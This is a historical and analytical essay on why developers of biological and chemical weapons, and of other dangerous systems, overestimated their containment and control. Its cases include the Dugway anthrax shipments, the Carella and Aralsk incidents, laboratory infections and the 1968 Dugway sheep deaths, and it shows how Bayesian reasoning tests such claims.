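# Why developers of dangerous systems overestimate their ability to control them

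## What a control claim is and how it can be tested

Between 2004 and 2015 a US Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, prepared 86 lots of killed anthrax bacteria and issued a "death certificate" for each. In May 2015 a private company found live spores in a shipment of this material.

A control claim is a developer's statement, or working assumption, that its barriers will keep a dangerous system from doing unintended harm. "Developer" here means anyone who builds or handles such a system. Governments with biological and chemical weapons programs made control claims about laboratories, test ranges and storage depots for much of the twentieth century. Companies that build advanced AI now make them about their models, and some of the environments they use to test those models failed in 2026. Overestimation means believing that one's performance or control is better than it is. The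 weapons programs left a long record of accidents that can be examined for overestimation, though a failed claim is not always a sign of it.

Many of the Dugway certificates were wrong. The laboratory still held 33 of the 86 lots, and when its staff retested them with a new method, 17 contained live spores, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the total at 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors. The Army's investigators concluded that the shipments had posed no risk to public health. They also found that the certificates claimed more certainty than any practical test could provide. To guarantee that a batch holds no live spores, a laboratory would have to test all of it, which would use it up. A test that consumes a tenth of a vial will miss a single live spore nine times in ten.

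### Terms

Containment means the physical or digital barriers intended to keep a pathogen, a chemical or an AI model inside a set boundary. The World Health Organization's safety guide *Risk assessment* (2020) counts laboratory working practices as part of containment, along with the design of the building and equipment. It calls the danger left once every precaution is in place "residual risk", and advises a laboratory that cannot accept this risk to add precautions or stop the work. A careful control claim allows for residual risk, but many do not. For example, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) quotes a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission who gave the chance of a nuclear accident in India as "1-in-infinity".

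A near miss, such as the one at Dugway, is a failure of one or more barriers that did little or no harm. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2020), however, reserves the term for events that expose nobody, so a worker who breathes in a pathogen and stays well has had an incident but not a near miss. Two countries that define the term differently will report different numbers of near misses for the same events.

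A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of exposure, such as infections per worker-year. Ten infections in a year would be alarming among a hundred workers but might not be among a hundred thousand.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves true. WHO's glossary applies the word to instruments, which technicians check against a known standard, and psychologists check people in much the same way. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) point out in *Calibration of probabilities* that someone who gives a proposition a 70% chance has not made a mistake just because it turns out false. But if the same person gives 70% to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with the judgements. Judging calibration therefore takes many cases, which makes control claims hard to check. If failures are as rare as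 a developer promises, an observer will have very little data to test the promise against.

### The programs and the treaties

Most of the weapons cases come from a handful of programs.

- 1916: Britain set up Porton Down, in Wiltshire, in response to Germany's first use of chemical weapons the year before, as the UK government's *100 years of defence operations at Porton Down* (2016) recounts. The US chemical program also dates from the First World War, according to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a declassified government paper.
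- 1925: The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and keep them. Several reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which by the account of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reduced the treaty to a promise not to use them first.
- 1940–1943: Porton Down took up biological warfare research in 1940 and ran anthrax trials on Gruinard, a Scottish island, in 1943, according to Dstl, the defence laboratory that now occupies the site. The US biological program opened its main laboratory at Camp Detrick, Maryland, in 1943.
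- 1956: Britain abandoned its offensive chemical weapons, and Porton Down's work became solely defensive, as The National Archives record.
- 1969: President Nixon ended the US biological weapons program. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) described the consequences of such weapons as "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". The United States kept its chemical weapons and renounced only their first use.
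- 1972–1975: The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons.
- 1974: The Soviet Union, which had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, founded Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that became the cover for a vast weapons program with 30,000 to 40,000 staff. The program's best-known accident, the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, happened at a military site. Western governments learned the program's scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989.
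- 1993–1997: The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, by the dates of the OPCW (2018), the body that carries it out.

The chemical weapons convention lets outsiders check more than the biological one does. Under the chemical treaty, states declare their relevant sites and OPCW inspectors visit them, as the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* explains. The biological treaty has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can consult the others or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Soviet Union, which held a veto on the Council, ratified the treaty in February 1975, ten months after it founded Biopreparat.

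### Four explanations that look alike from outside

When a control claim fails, an outsider sees an assurance followed by an accident. That sequence can have several explanations. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, sort the forecasting errors behind late and over-budget construction projects into honest mistakes, deception and bad luck, and observe that managers usually blame bad luck. Dangerous technologies require a fourth category, silence, because a weapons program may make no public forecast.

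In an honest misjudgement, the developer believed the claim and was wrong, and internal papers from the time show the same confidence as the public statements. In a deliberate misstatement, the developer knew the claim was wrong, and the internal papers show worse odds than the press release. In a case of silence, the developer knew of a danger or failure and told nobody outside, so neighbours and officials went on assuming that the barriers held. In a case of bad luck, the estimate was sound and the unlikely event happened anyway. A single accident cannot establish bad luck, because it looks the same whether the true odds were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

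Only an honest misjudgement counts as overestimation. A developer who lies about a risk may have judged it correctly, and better training in probability would not prevent the lie. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors propose transparency, accountability and changed incentives as remedies for deception, and recommend forecasting from the results of similar past projects to reduce honest error.

One failure can also mix several of these. The Sydney Opera House had a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of about 1,400%. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, says that politicians published about an eighth of the real budget to get the building approved, and that the true overrun was nearer 100%. He had reason to defend his father, who took the blame. If he is right, most of the 1,400% came from a political decision and much less from misjudgement, and nobody could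 have worked out the split from the total. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that deliberate misrepresentation is usually the main source of bias on big projects that get close attention from top management, while honest optimism dominates on small ones. This hypothesis comes from project management, but it is still a reason not to assume that every wrong assurance from a prestigious program was sincere.

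Dugway shows signs of all four. The laboratory's original tests found no live spores, so those who issued the certificates could have believed them. The Army's investigators also found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced documents used to certify that the material was dead. Staff did not report some mishaps to the chain of command, and managers played down others in their reports to headquarters. Irradiated spores may also be able to repair themselves over the years, which would mean that some lots passed a fair test and revived later. This is a weak argument for bad luck, because earlier research had already raised the possibility and a sound estimate would have allowed for it. The investigators, who were examining their own service, could not say which of these caused the shipments.

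Such cases can be compared by asking what the developer claimed or assumed, which barrier failed, whom the failure harmed, who noticed it, and how long the public waited to hear about it. At Dugway, the claim was that the lots held no live spores. The irradiation failed, and so did the test meant to catch its failures. The Army found no danger to the public. An outside company noticed the problem, after years in which government inspectors had visited every two or three years but had not reviewed the production protocols. The public waited up to eleven years, counting from the first live shipments in 2004, though the laboratory itself seems not to have known about them for most of that time.

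People usually pay too little attention to who noticed a failure. If outsiders find a developer's failure by chance, there are probably others that nobody has found.

### Testing a claim against a failure

A control claim that includes a probability can be tested, even by a single event. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a containment failure at 1 in 1,000 and a sceptic puts it at 1 in 10. An observer gives 90% credence to the developer's figure and 10% to the sceptic's, and containment then fails in the first year.

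On the developer's figure, the probability of a failure that year was 0.001. On the sceptic's it was 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies each of these by the credence the observer started with and takes the developer's share of the total:

(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0009 ÷ 0.0109 ≈ 0.083

Credence in the developer's figure falls from 90% to about 8%. The failure was a hundred times more likely if the sceptic was right, so the odds shift from 9 to 1 in the developer's favour to about 11 to 1 against.

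A year without a failure changes the observer's credence much less than a failure does. It would have raised credence in the developer's figure only from 90% to just under 91%, because even the sceptic expects nine such years in ten. After the failure, it would take about 44 years in a row without another to restore the observer's original credence. A few years without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the risk is very low.

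The observer also had reason to be cautious before anything failed. Averaged over the two figures, the chance of a failure in the first year was about 1.1%, eleven times what the developer had stated, and nearly all of it came from the possibility that the developer was wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point about expert reports on catastrophes. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the disaster then happened, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion event. The paper also argues that a flaw is more likely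 to mean the risk was understated than overstated, because when the stated figure is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

The worked example simplifies real cases in a few ways. It allows only two figures, but an observer who also considered 1 in 100 would move some credence there. It treats the event as a complete failure of containment, but a near miss is mainly evidence about the barrier that gave way. Most seriously, it assumes the observer was already watching this developer. If a thousand developers each correctly claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure per year, about one will fail in an average year, and anyone looking for failures will find that one. Dugway, for example, is well known because it failed. A base rate guards against this bias because it also counts the years in which nothing happened.

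Nuclear power has enough operating years to allow a real test of control claims. Reactor makers calculate how often a reactor will suffer core damage, and Raju collected figures for three designs on offer to India, ranging from about 1 in 10 million to 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and had suffered eight core-damage accidents, or one for every 1,906 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, the expected number of accidents would be 0.0015. Counting the three reactors at Fukushima as one accident lowers the total only to six.

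Raju found the low figures almost impossible to reconcile with the accident record, even after allowing for regional differences and steep improvement in safety over time. Allowing for improvement matters because the makers could answer that the accidents happened in older reactors and that the industry has learned from them. The finding is strong evidence against the method behind the figures, though it cannot settle how safe one new design is. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, reports that almost all earlier studies came to the same conclusion about the industry's calculations.

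The weakness comes partly from how engineers combine barriers. In 1966 General Electric estimated the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a million by multiplying the failure odds of three subsystems, each expected to fail once in a hundred years. This calculation is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. A single event can disable many backups at once, as the 2011 tsunami did when it knocked out 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators.

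## Accidents in biological weapons programs

The evidence on accidents in biological weapons programs consists of case reports of very uneven quality, whereas the nuclear industry has records covering 15,000 reactor-years. A case report can show which barrier failed and occasionally what officials believed beforehand, but the reports can't show how often accidents happened, because nobody knows how many cases are missing. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, collected 71 accidents and deliberate releases and found that most known incidents were disclosed only in retrospect, often by an outside party. Workers who expect blame, laboratories that expect to lose funding, and governments that expect embarrassment all have reason to hide accidents.

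### Trials in the open air

Britain began exploding anthrax bombs near tethered sheep on Gruinard Island in the summer of 1942. The sea was supposed to keep the anthrax there, but early in 1943 the disease killed several dozen farm animals on the mainland opposite, most likely because an infected carcass had drifted across. Officials compensated the owners and let them believe that the carcass had come from a passing ship, and no full account became public for decades.

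Anthrax spores from the wartime trials stayed in Gruinard's soil for decades. The Ministry of Defence kept people off the island until it had soaked the ground with formaldehyde and seawater in 1986, and it declared the island safe only in 1990, 48 years after the first bomb. No wartime forecast of how long the contamination would last seems to survive, so although the case involved an accident and a very long clean-up, it does not by itself show that the developers were overconfident.

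*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) includes an account of Soviet biological weapons testing on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea. Its writer, Bakyt Atshabar, who directed a Kazakh institute for infectious diseases, reports that experts who had worked on the island thought they had removed the danger completely by killing the rodents before each test and cleaning up afterwards. Officials also counted on the summer sun to disinfect the ground, but sunlight kills only exposed microbes and does not reach spores under the soil. In 1988 the military shipped surplus anthrax to the island, mixed it with bleach and buried it, and some of the spores survived. By then, buried spores had kept Gruinard, the Scottish island where Britain tested anthrax, closed for more than forty years. The Soviet experts seem to have overestimated their control, though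 they were defending their own work when they made the claim and may have overstated their confidence.

### The *Carella*

Operation Cauldron, in 1952, was one of five series of sea trials that Porton Down ran between 1948 and 1955. The precautions for participants were elaborate. Duxbury (2023), working from the archives, describes how scientists exposed caged guinea pigs and monkeys on a floating pontoon and then moved them to a laboratory ship, HMS *Ben Lomond*, which had separate "clean" and "dirty" holds. The men on the pontoon wore full protective suits. To protect everyone else, the Navy notified shipping of a danger zone off the Isle of Lewis and had a tug to keep it clear, according to the film description in Igualdad Animal's *Operation CAULDRON 1952*.

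On the evening of 15 September the trawler *Carella* sailed through the zone during a plague trial. The captain of the *Ben Lomond* signalled to the Admiralty that the trawler had ignored warnings and crossed after the release. But according to a BBC radio summary in History News Network's *Operation Cauldron*, he saw the trawler coming and ordered the trial to continue. The captain had an obvious interest in blaming the trawler. If the BBC's version is right, the warning system worked and the captain overrode it.

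The Navy decided to watch the crew of the trawler *Carella* without telling them anything. *Britain's secret plague bomb sprayed trawler, says report* (Leigh and Lashmar, 1985) describes a destroyer that carried medical supplies and stayed over the horizon, tuned to the trawler's radio frequency. If a distress call came, the Navy would board the trawler and tell the destroyer's doctor what the supplies were for. Pneumonic plague takes about six days to appear and then kills within three or four, which left little time for this plan to work. Leigh and Lashmar report that the *Carella* was sailing out to Iceland, but her captain signalled that she was heading home to Fleetwood. If so, the crew could have been ashore with their families before anyone knew whether they were infected. *How does an accident become an experiment?* (Balmer, 2004) treats the incident as an accident that became an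 experiment, since officials were now observing people who had not agreed to take part.

Nobody fell ill, probably because plague was a poor weapon. The droplets did not travel far, and according to Duxbury's figures, the Cauldron trials infected only 38% of the monkeys placed in the path of the plague clouds.

The Navy disciplined the range safety officer and added precautions for the next summer's trials. The head of the Navy ordered all but one copy of the incident report destroyed. In 1979, 27 years after those involved chose to keep the incident quiet, the local MP asked about rumours of the trials. The defence secretary, Francis Pym, replied on his officials' advice that they "did not impinge in any way on the general public". This assurance was false, but Leigh and Lashmar saw no reason to think that Pym knew it, so he may have given it in good faith.

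Newspapers broke the story in 1985, and the BBC reported on the official papers in 2005. It added that islanders had regarded the trials as an open secret, a claim that Willis (2013) calls extremely dubious in *Carella Incident and Operation Cauldron*. None of these accounts quotes a pre-trial estimate of the chance that a ship would enter the zone. The planners evidently assumed that a notice and a tug would be enough to keep ships out, but nobody can say how confident they were.

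### Smallpox on the Aral Sea

A similar boundary seems to have failed nineteen years later at Vozrozhdeniye. The island was attractive as a test range because water surrounded it, the heat and sun would kill microbes quickly, and the wind blew predictably from north to south. The military housed its troops and their families upwind, at the northern end, which had a children's playground. Ships had orders to stay at least 40 kilometres away.

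At the end of July 1971, the research vessel *Lev Berg* passed south of the island. General Pyotr Burgasov, a former chief sanitary physician of the country, said in a 2001 interview that a research ship had come within 15 kilometres of the island and that a technician on its deck had been infected by a smallpox weapon exploded there.

The ship's youngest researcher, a 24-year-old woman who spent most of her time on deck casting nets, went home to the city of Aralsk and fell ill with smallpox. One doctor gave her antibiotics and aspirin, and another mistook her brother's rash for hives. Neither had much reason to suspect smallpox, because the Soviet Union had not reported a case for ten years. Hospital doctors recognised the disease on 21 September, about six weeks after she fell ill. Ten people caught it, and a young woman and two infants, all unvaccinated, died. The authorities cut off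 transport to the city and vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in under two weeks.

Soviet officials did not report the 1971 outbreak to the World Health Organization. Burgasov recalled telephoning Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who ordered him not to say another word about it. The health officials who wrote the secret report on the outbreak may not have known about the weapons test. They considered whether the infection had been picked up in port, brought from the Afghan border, or spread through goods at the local market. The outbreak became widely known only in 2002, when Tucker and Zilinskas published that report.

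The evidence for a weapons test is circumstantial, and Rigdon and Fricker's *Smallpox Aralsk Incident* also describes it that way. Alan Zelicoff, a physician who analysed the outbreak for Tucker and Zilinskas, began with the dates. Smallpox usually appears 11 to 15 days after infection. According to the official report, the researcher fell ill on 6 August, only eight days after the ship's first port call in the relevant part of the voyage, too soon for her to have been infected there. She told Zelicoff in 2002 that she had fallen ill on 11 or 12 August, and that she had never gone ashore because only men were allowed off the ship.

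Her dates fit the port calls of 29 and 31 July as well as they fit the ship's passage near the island around 30 July. The case against the ports therefore depends mainly on her memory of staying aboard, and to a lesser extent on the fact that the men who went ashore stayed healthy.

Zelicoff also suspected an unusual strain of the virus, because 3 of the 10 patients had the rare haemorrhagic form of smallpox, compared with 5 of 175 in a Yugoslav outbreak the following year. With so few patients, this is weak evidence of an unusual strain.

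Burgasov's testimony has weaknesses. He wrongly said that everyone infected had died, and he gave no year for the test, as the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL pointed out. He is also notorious for blaming the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak on contaminated meat. But here he was admitting something that embarrassed his own side, and he was senior enough to have known about it. He sounded rather proud of the weapon, though, so the admission may have been partly a boast.

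If he was right, the sun and heat did not kill the virus quickly enough to protect a ship 15 kilometres away. The 40-kilometre rule suggests that the planners had not relied on the weather alone. But nobody turned the ship back, and the wind carried the smallpox towards it and away from the soldiers' families.

### Deaths at Fort Detrick and Porton Down

The best record of what safety staff believed comes from Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick. Nobody there died of a laboratory infection during the Second World War, although managers had prepared for secret autopsies and sealed caskets. Nobody recorded an outbreak in the neighbouring town of Frederick either. Officials had feared that one "would be disastrous because of the resultant publicity". *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) attributes some of this safety record to penicillin and much of it to luck. In the late 1940s, Detrick's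 safety staff tested the sewage treatment system with a supposedly harmless microbe in place of anthrax and found that the system could not kill its spores. Live anthrax could have gone down the drains throughout the war without anyone noticing, so the clean record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked.

Arnold Wedum, who led safety work at Detrick for more than two decades, believed that completely controlling airflow could in principle prevent every laboratory infection. He had good grounds for this, since his group had shown that ordinary tasks such as pipetting threw droplets of live microbes into the air, which could explain many infections that had puzzled microbiologists. The remedy was to work inside ventilated or airtight cabinets, and by 1953 Detrick had 62 of them. Even so, two workers died of inhaled anthrax, in 1951 and 1958, and a third died of viral encephalitis in 1964.

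In early 1960 Wedum wrote in Detrick's safety bulletin that infections had not fallen in six years and that "we are not reaching our safety objectives". He explained that airtight cabinets for everyone would have reduced infections further, but buying them would have cut into the research budget, so Detrick reserved them for selected work. He warned that if the scientists succeeded in making some pathogens more dangerous, the current infection rate would force certain projects to slow down or stop.

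Wedum had described what was possible in principle rather than forecasting what would happen, and he acknowledged in writing when the results fell short, so it would be wrong to call this overestimation. His employers knew that airtight cabinets were a better barrier but bought them slowly. Infections fell in the 1960s, once Detrick had enough of them.

Some of Detrick's other barriers were weak in practice. In 1950 the safety staff banned mouth pipetting, in which a worker sucks liquid up a glass tube, but they were still trying to stop it in the 1960s. In a 1959 survey, only 49% of laboratory workers said their supervisor always encouraged them to report minor accidents. When a worker caught plague that year, Detrick delayed telling the World Health Organization because the Soviet premier was visiting the United States.

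The best-known death in Porton Down's biological laboratories is that of Geoffrey Bacon, a scientist who caught pneumonic plague at work and died in August 1962. In 1976 another Porton worker caught Ebola when he pricked his thumb through a glove while handling the virus, but he recovered. No official estimate of these risks from before the accidents seems to survive, so neither case is evidence of overconfidence.

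Most laboratory infections stop with the worker, but an infected person can carry a pathogen a long way. In the late 1930s A. L. Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet military institute, caught plague while testing a new plague vaccine. He did not know he was infected when he travelled to Moscow to report on the vaccine's progress. He infected two people there, and all three died. According to a Soviet weapons scientist whom Tucker and Zilinskas cite, quick action by the city's health authorities prevented a wider outbreak.

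### Nikolai Ustinov and the Alibek memoir

Nikolai Ustinov headed a division at Vector, a Siberian virology institute that belonged to Biopreparat. In 1988 he stuck himself with a needle carrying Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and he died on 30 April. The best-known account is in the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992.

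Two sources besides Alibek report the death. Tucker and Zilinskas based their account on Zilinskas's 1999 interview with another Soviet weapons scientist. In The Moscow Times' *Scientist Dies in Lab Accident*, a spokeswoman for the institute confirmed that one researcher had died of Marburg in 1988 and that another had caught it in 1990 and survived.

The more dramatic details are less well supported. In *Biohazard*, Alibek says that Ustinov was holding a guinea pig by hand when he should have strapped it down, and that his gloves were thinner than the rules required. Harmon (2002), in *Germs*, repeats other parts of the story without giving a source. Ustinov supposedly recorded his own decline in a journal with blood-spotted pages. Supposedly, his colleagues also found that the virus had mutated in his body, and they made it into a weapon called "Variant U". Alibek seems to be the only source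 for all of this. Vogel notes that one of the most virulent anthrax strains at Detrick, in Maryland, came from the body of William Boyles, the worker who died in 1951. This similar case makes Variant U more plausible but does not confirm it.

Alibek was senior enough to know what happened at Vector in the 1980s, but he is less dependable on events before his time. Tucker and Zilinskas compare his account of the program's origins, in which the secret police worked on typhus, with that of two historians who describe early work on anthrax and botulinum toxin under a laboratory director named Ginsburg. Without access to the Soviet archives, they could not say which account was right. German intelligence counted seven Soviet biological weapons institutes at the start of the Second World War, while Alibek names two major ones.

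It is also unclear how advanced the later program was. The Press Herald reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the program, concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the genetically engineered strains were nowhere near becoming weapons. Readers of Alibek's memoir usually get a more alarming picture. After defecting, Alibek worked in the American biodefence business, where such a picture could have helped him.

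No surviving statement records how safe Vector considered its needle work before 1988, so Ustinov's death is not by itself evidence of overconfidence. In May 2004, after the Soviet weapons program had ended, Antonina Presnyakova was drawing blood from an infected guinea pig at Vector when a needle went through her two layers of gloves. She died of Ebola two weeks later. CIDRAP's *Russian scientist dies of Ebola after lab accident* (2004) quotes a news report as saying, "Her hand just slipped." Her death is harder to excuse than Ustinov's because two accidental Marburg infections had already given Vector's managers good reason to doubt that thin gloves and careful handling were enough.

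Another Russian researcher had already died of Ebola in the 1990s, after she was cut through her gloves. She hid the accident from her bosses until it was too late, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Ebola crisis rekindles concerns about secret research in Russian military labs* (2014).

### Reports from China, 1942

Japan's biological warfare units experimented on prisoners and spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians. During a 1942 Japanese campaign in Zhejiang province, they contaminated parts of the province. By one account, Japanese troops then entered a contaminated area, where more than 10,000 of them fell ill, mainly with cholera, and over 1,700 died.

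This account comes from a Japanese prisoner whom American forces questioned later in the war. He had not counted the casualties himself but said he had seen the figures at a headquarters in Nanjing. No known Japanese record confirms them. Cholera and dysentery were also common in wartime China, so soldiers could have caught them without any attack. The testimony suggests that the episode may have happened, but it is too weak to establish the casualty figures.

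If the accident the prisoner described did happen, it was of a kind that had been predicted. Vogel recounts that Leon Fox, a US Army doctor, argued in 1933 that an army which released plague-carrying rats would only infect both sides. There is no evidence of whether the Japanese commanders had considered this danger. Even if the prisoner's account is entirely accurate, it is evidence of an accident but little evidence of how confident the commanders were.

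### The 2001 anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. A doctor in Florida identified the first case, and the public knew of the attack within days.

The 2001 anthrax attack was a failure of insider control, meaning the checks on people whom a laboratory trusts with its pathogens. No containment equipment had failed, and the United States had already given up its biological weapons. Manheim and Lewis point out that the attack was possible only because the attacker had access to a research laboratory's samples and experience growing them. Before 2001, federal rules covered the shipment of dangerous pathogens between laboratories but did not require the FBI to vet everyone who worked with them. Congress added that requirement after the attack. Until then, the working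 assumption had been that an established scientist with a reason to handle anthrax could be trusted with it.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, had prepared and mailed the 2001 anthrax letters alone. He had earlier helped the FBI examine some of the evidence. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. Investigators had found rare genetic variants in the spores from the letters and matched them to a flask in his care. They also relied on circumstantial evidence, including his late nights alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings.

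At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the science and reported in 2011. It agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which is used in laboratory research, and that the genetic evidence was consistent with Ivins's flask as the source. But it found the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, because the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture and the investigators had not explored this possibility thoroughly. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it did not judge whether Ivins was guilty.

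These reservations bear more on whether Ivins was guilty than on whether laboratories can control their pathogens. The FBI had already spent years pursuing another former Detrick scientist, whom the government later cleared and compensated, so it could have been wrong a second time. Even if Ivins was innocent, purified spores of a laboratory strain almost certainly came from someone with laboratory access.

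### The barriers that failed most often

The barrier between worker and pathogen failed more often than any other in these cases. Its failure caused the deaths at Detrick, Porton Down and Vector, and in Berlin. In at least four of the accidents, in Britain and Russia, a sharp object pierced a glove. These failures mostly harmed people who knew their work was dangerous.

Steps meant to kill or dispose of the pathogen come next, having failed at Gruinard, in the burial pits on Vozrozhdeniye, in Detrick's sewage system and later at Dugway. The boundary around a test range failed to protect the *Carella* and probably the *Lev Berg*, both times exposing people who didn't know they were at risk. Controls on insiders failed once, killing five people.

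This ranking partly reflects which accidents leave evidence. A worker's death leaves a body and usually a file, but a leak through the drains goes undetected unless someone tests them, so failed disposal was probably more common than these cases suggest.

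## Accidents in chemical weapons programs, and a disposal program that did better

A chemical weapon cannot multiply, so an accident with one harms only the people and animals that the chemical reaches. One such accident killed thousands of sheep near Dugway Proving Ground in 1968. Unlike most of the biological cases, it left a detailed statement of why the developer had thought its testing was safe.

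### The Dugway sheep

At 5:30 p.m. on 13 March 1968, an Air Force jet flew low over Dugway and sprayed 320 gallons of VX, an oily nerve agent that stays lethal on the ground for days. Sheep in Skull Valley, the nearest of them 27 miles away, began to fall ill the next day, and thousands soon died.

On 25 March, Brigadier General William Stone, who led the Army's investigation, answered a senator's questions about the test. His answers, printed in Utah Farm Bureau News (1968), describe a careful procedure. Before using any VX, the Army had flown one trial with water in the tanks and seven with a simulant, a supposedly harmless substitute. On the day of the test, the pilot made two dry runs along a line of smoke pots while ground cameras tracked the aircraft. Stone said there was "no evidence that toxic clouds ever escaped the confines of the proving ground". He added that the nearest inhabited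 area housed the wives and children of Dugway's own scientists. The Army therefore probably believed, at least before the test, that toxic clouds stayed within the proving ground.

The claim relied on a long record, but mostly with a different kind of nerve agent. Stone cited more than a hundred successful spray trials, begun in 1953, with agents that evaporate quickly. Deseret News' *Lethal breeze* draws on Army documents that list 1,635 open-air trials and demonstrations with nerve agents at Dugway between 1951 and 1969. Only 13 of these sprayed VX from aircraft tanks. Those 13 are the closer match for the test that went wrong, so the one known escape is better compared with them than with all 1,635. That makes the record look much worse, although 13 trials are too few to give a reliable rate.

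The lack of evidence also depended on how hard anyone had looked. In two VX tests in 1962, only 4% and 11% of the nerve agent reached the ground inside the sampling area. The rest may have stayed on the base, which is about the size of Rhode Island, but the measurements could not show where it went. For the 1968 test, the Army estimated that 44% to 73% of the VX landed within a mile of the release line, which left roughly 740 to 1,530 pounds to travel farther.

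Distance failed to protect the sheep, partly because of the weather. Gusts reached about 35 miles an hour that afternoon, and a weak front was in the area. Woolf (1998), in *Army*, a Salt Lake Tribune story, reports that the wind later began blowing from the west, which could have carried the VX over the herds. Rain may then have washed it onto the grass and snow that the sheep were eating. Later reports also blamed a faulty tank that kept spraying as the jet climbed.

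The Army's first statements were misleading at best. On 18 March a government investigator advised the rancher Alvin Hatch to ask Dugway whether it had been testing nerve agents. Colonel James Watts, who commanded the base and had been in charge of the test, referred Hatch to the scientific director. Hatch was told that no testing was going on that could harm his sheep, according to the chronology in Utah Farm Bureau News. Three days later Army officials at Dugway assured him and several reporters that the base's testing methods could not have hurt the sheep or any other living thing. Before the group got back to Salt Lake City, the networks were reporting the test. Senator Frank Moss had asked the Pentagon what Dugway had been doing, and his staff had released the reply before the Pentagon told them it was for official use only.

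It is hard to tell whether the denials were lies. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate* reports that Dugway's spokespeople denied testing any weapons in the days before the deaths, which was false. But Capital Research Center's *A mighty wind* (2014) reprints a long passage by the journalist Seymour Hersh, who quoted a spokesman as saying "we hadn't been running any tests that would cause this". Someone who assumed that a spray 27 miles away was harmless could have said that sincerely. Either way, ranchers later said that the denials had deprived them of the chance to treat their sheep, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024).

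In April a federal disease laboratory in Atlanta found that the dead sheep and their forage contained the same chemical as a sample the Army had supplied. That month the Defense Department conceded that the evidence "points to the Army's involvement", but said that too many questions remained to place blame.

The ranchers claimed compensation for 6,249 sheep, of which 4,372 had died and 1,877 had to be destroyed. Dugway's safety office had counted only 3,843 dead, and some later accounts give 7,000, which is more than the ranchers claimed. In August 1968 the Army agreed to pay $5,000 towards a claim of $376,685, and the rest needed the approval of Congress. The Army secretary said the payment was not a finding of negligence, according to Press' *Compensation To Farmers* (1968). Smithsonian magazine reports that the Army paid the full amount. Deseret News' *Nerve gas likely caused lifelong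 ills* (1994) puts the settlement at $1 million, a figure that may include the company's separate claim for land it could no longer use.

The Army's scientists were more definite than its spokesmen. In 1970 researchers at Edgewood Arsenal, the Army's chemical laboratory in Maryland, reported that snow and grass samples from the area had contained VX, and called the evidence "incontrovertible". They were less sure about the amount, writing that "it is possible that" there had been enough to kill the sheep. Some later accounts omit those words, which makes the report sound more conclusive than it was. In 1972 Edgewood reported that sheep fed grass with VX on it showed exactly the symptoms seen in Skull Valley, while sheep fed common insecticides showed different symptoms.

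The Army kept the 1970 report confidential until 1978 and apparently did not circulate it outside the military even then. The public learned of it from Woolf's story on 1 January 1998, almost thirty years after the sheep died. Dugway's commander at the time, Colonel John Como, still said only that the test "may have" contributed to the deaths and that the Army did not accept responsibility.

Some people doubt that VX was to blame. Capital Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, points out that herders, dogs and horses near the sheep stayed well, that some symptoms did not look like nerve agent poisoning, and that a nearby ranch had sprayed insecticide at about the same time. It also quotes C. Grant Ash, a former scientific director of the Army's test center in Utah, who believed the generals had accepted blame for political reasons.

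These doubts do not hold up well. Utah's agriculture department dated the spraying to 15 March, the day after the sheep fell ill, and found no serious losses in that ranch's own herds. The sheep's blood was low in cholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents attack, and the insecticide, heptachlor, does not block it. Dogs and people do not graze, and the horses were eating alfalfa. The 1972 feeding experiment largely resolves the doubt about symptoms. Ash may be right about the generals' motives, but those motives would not affect the chemical evidence.

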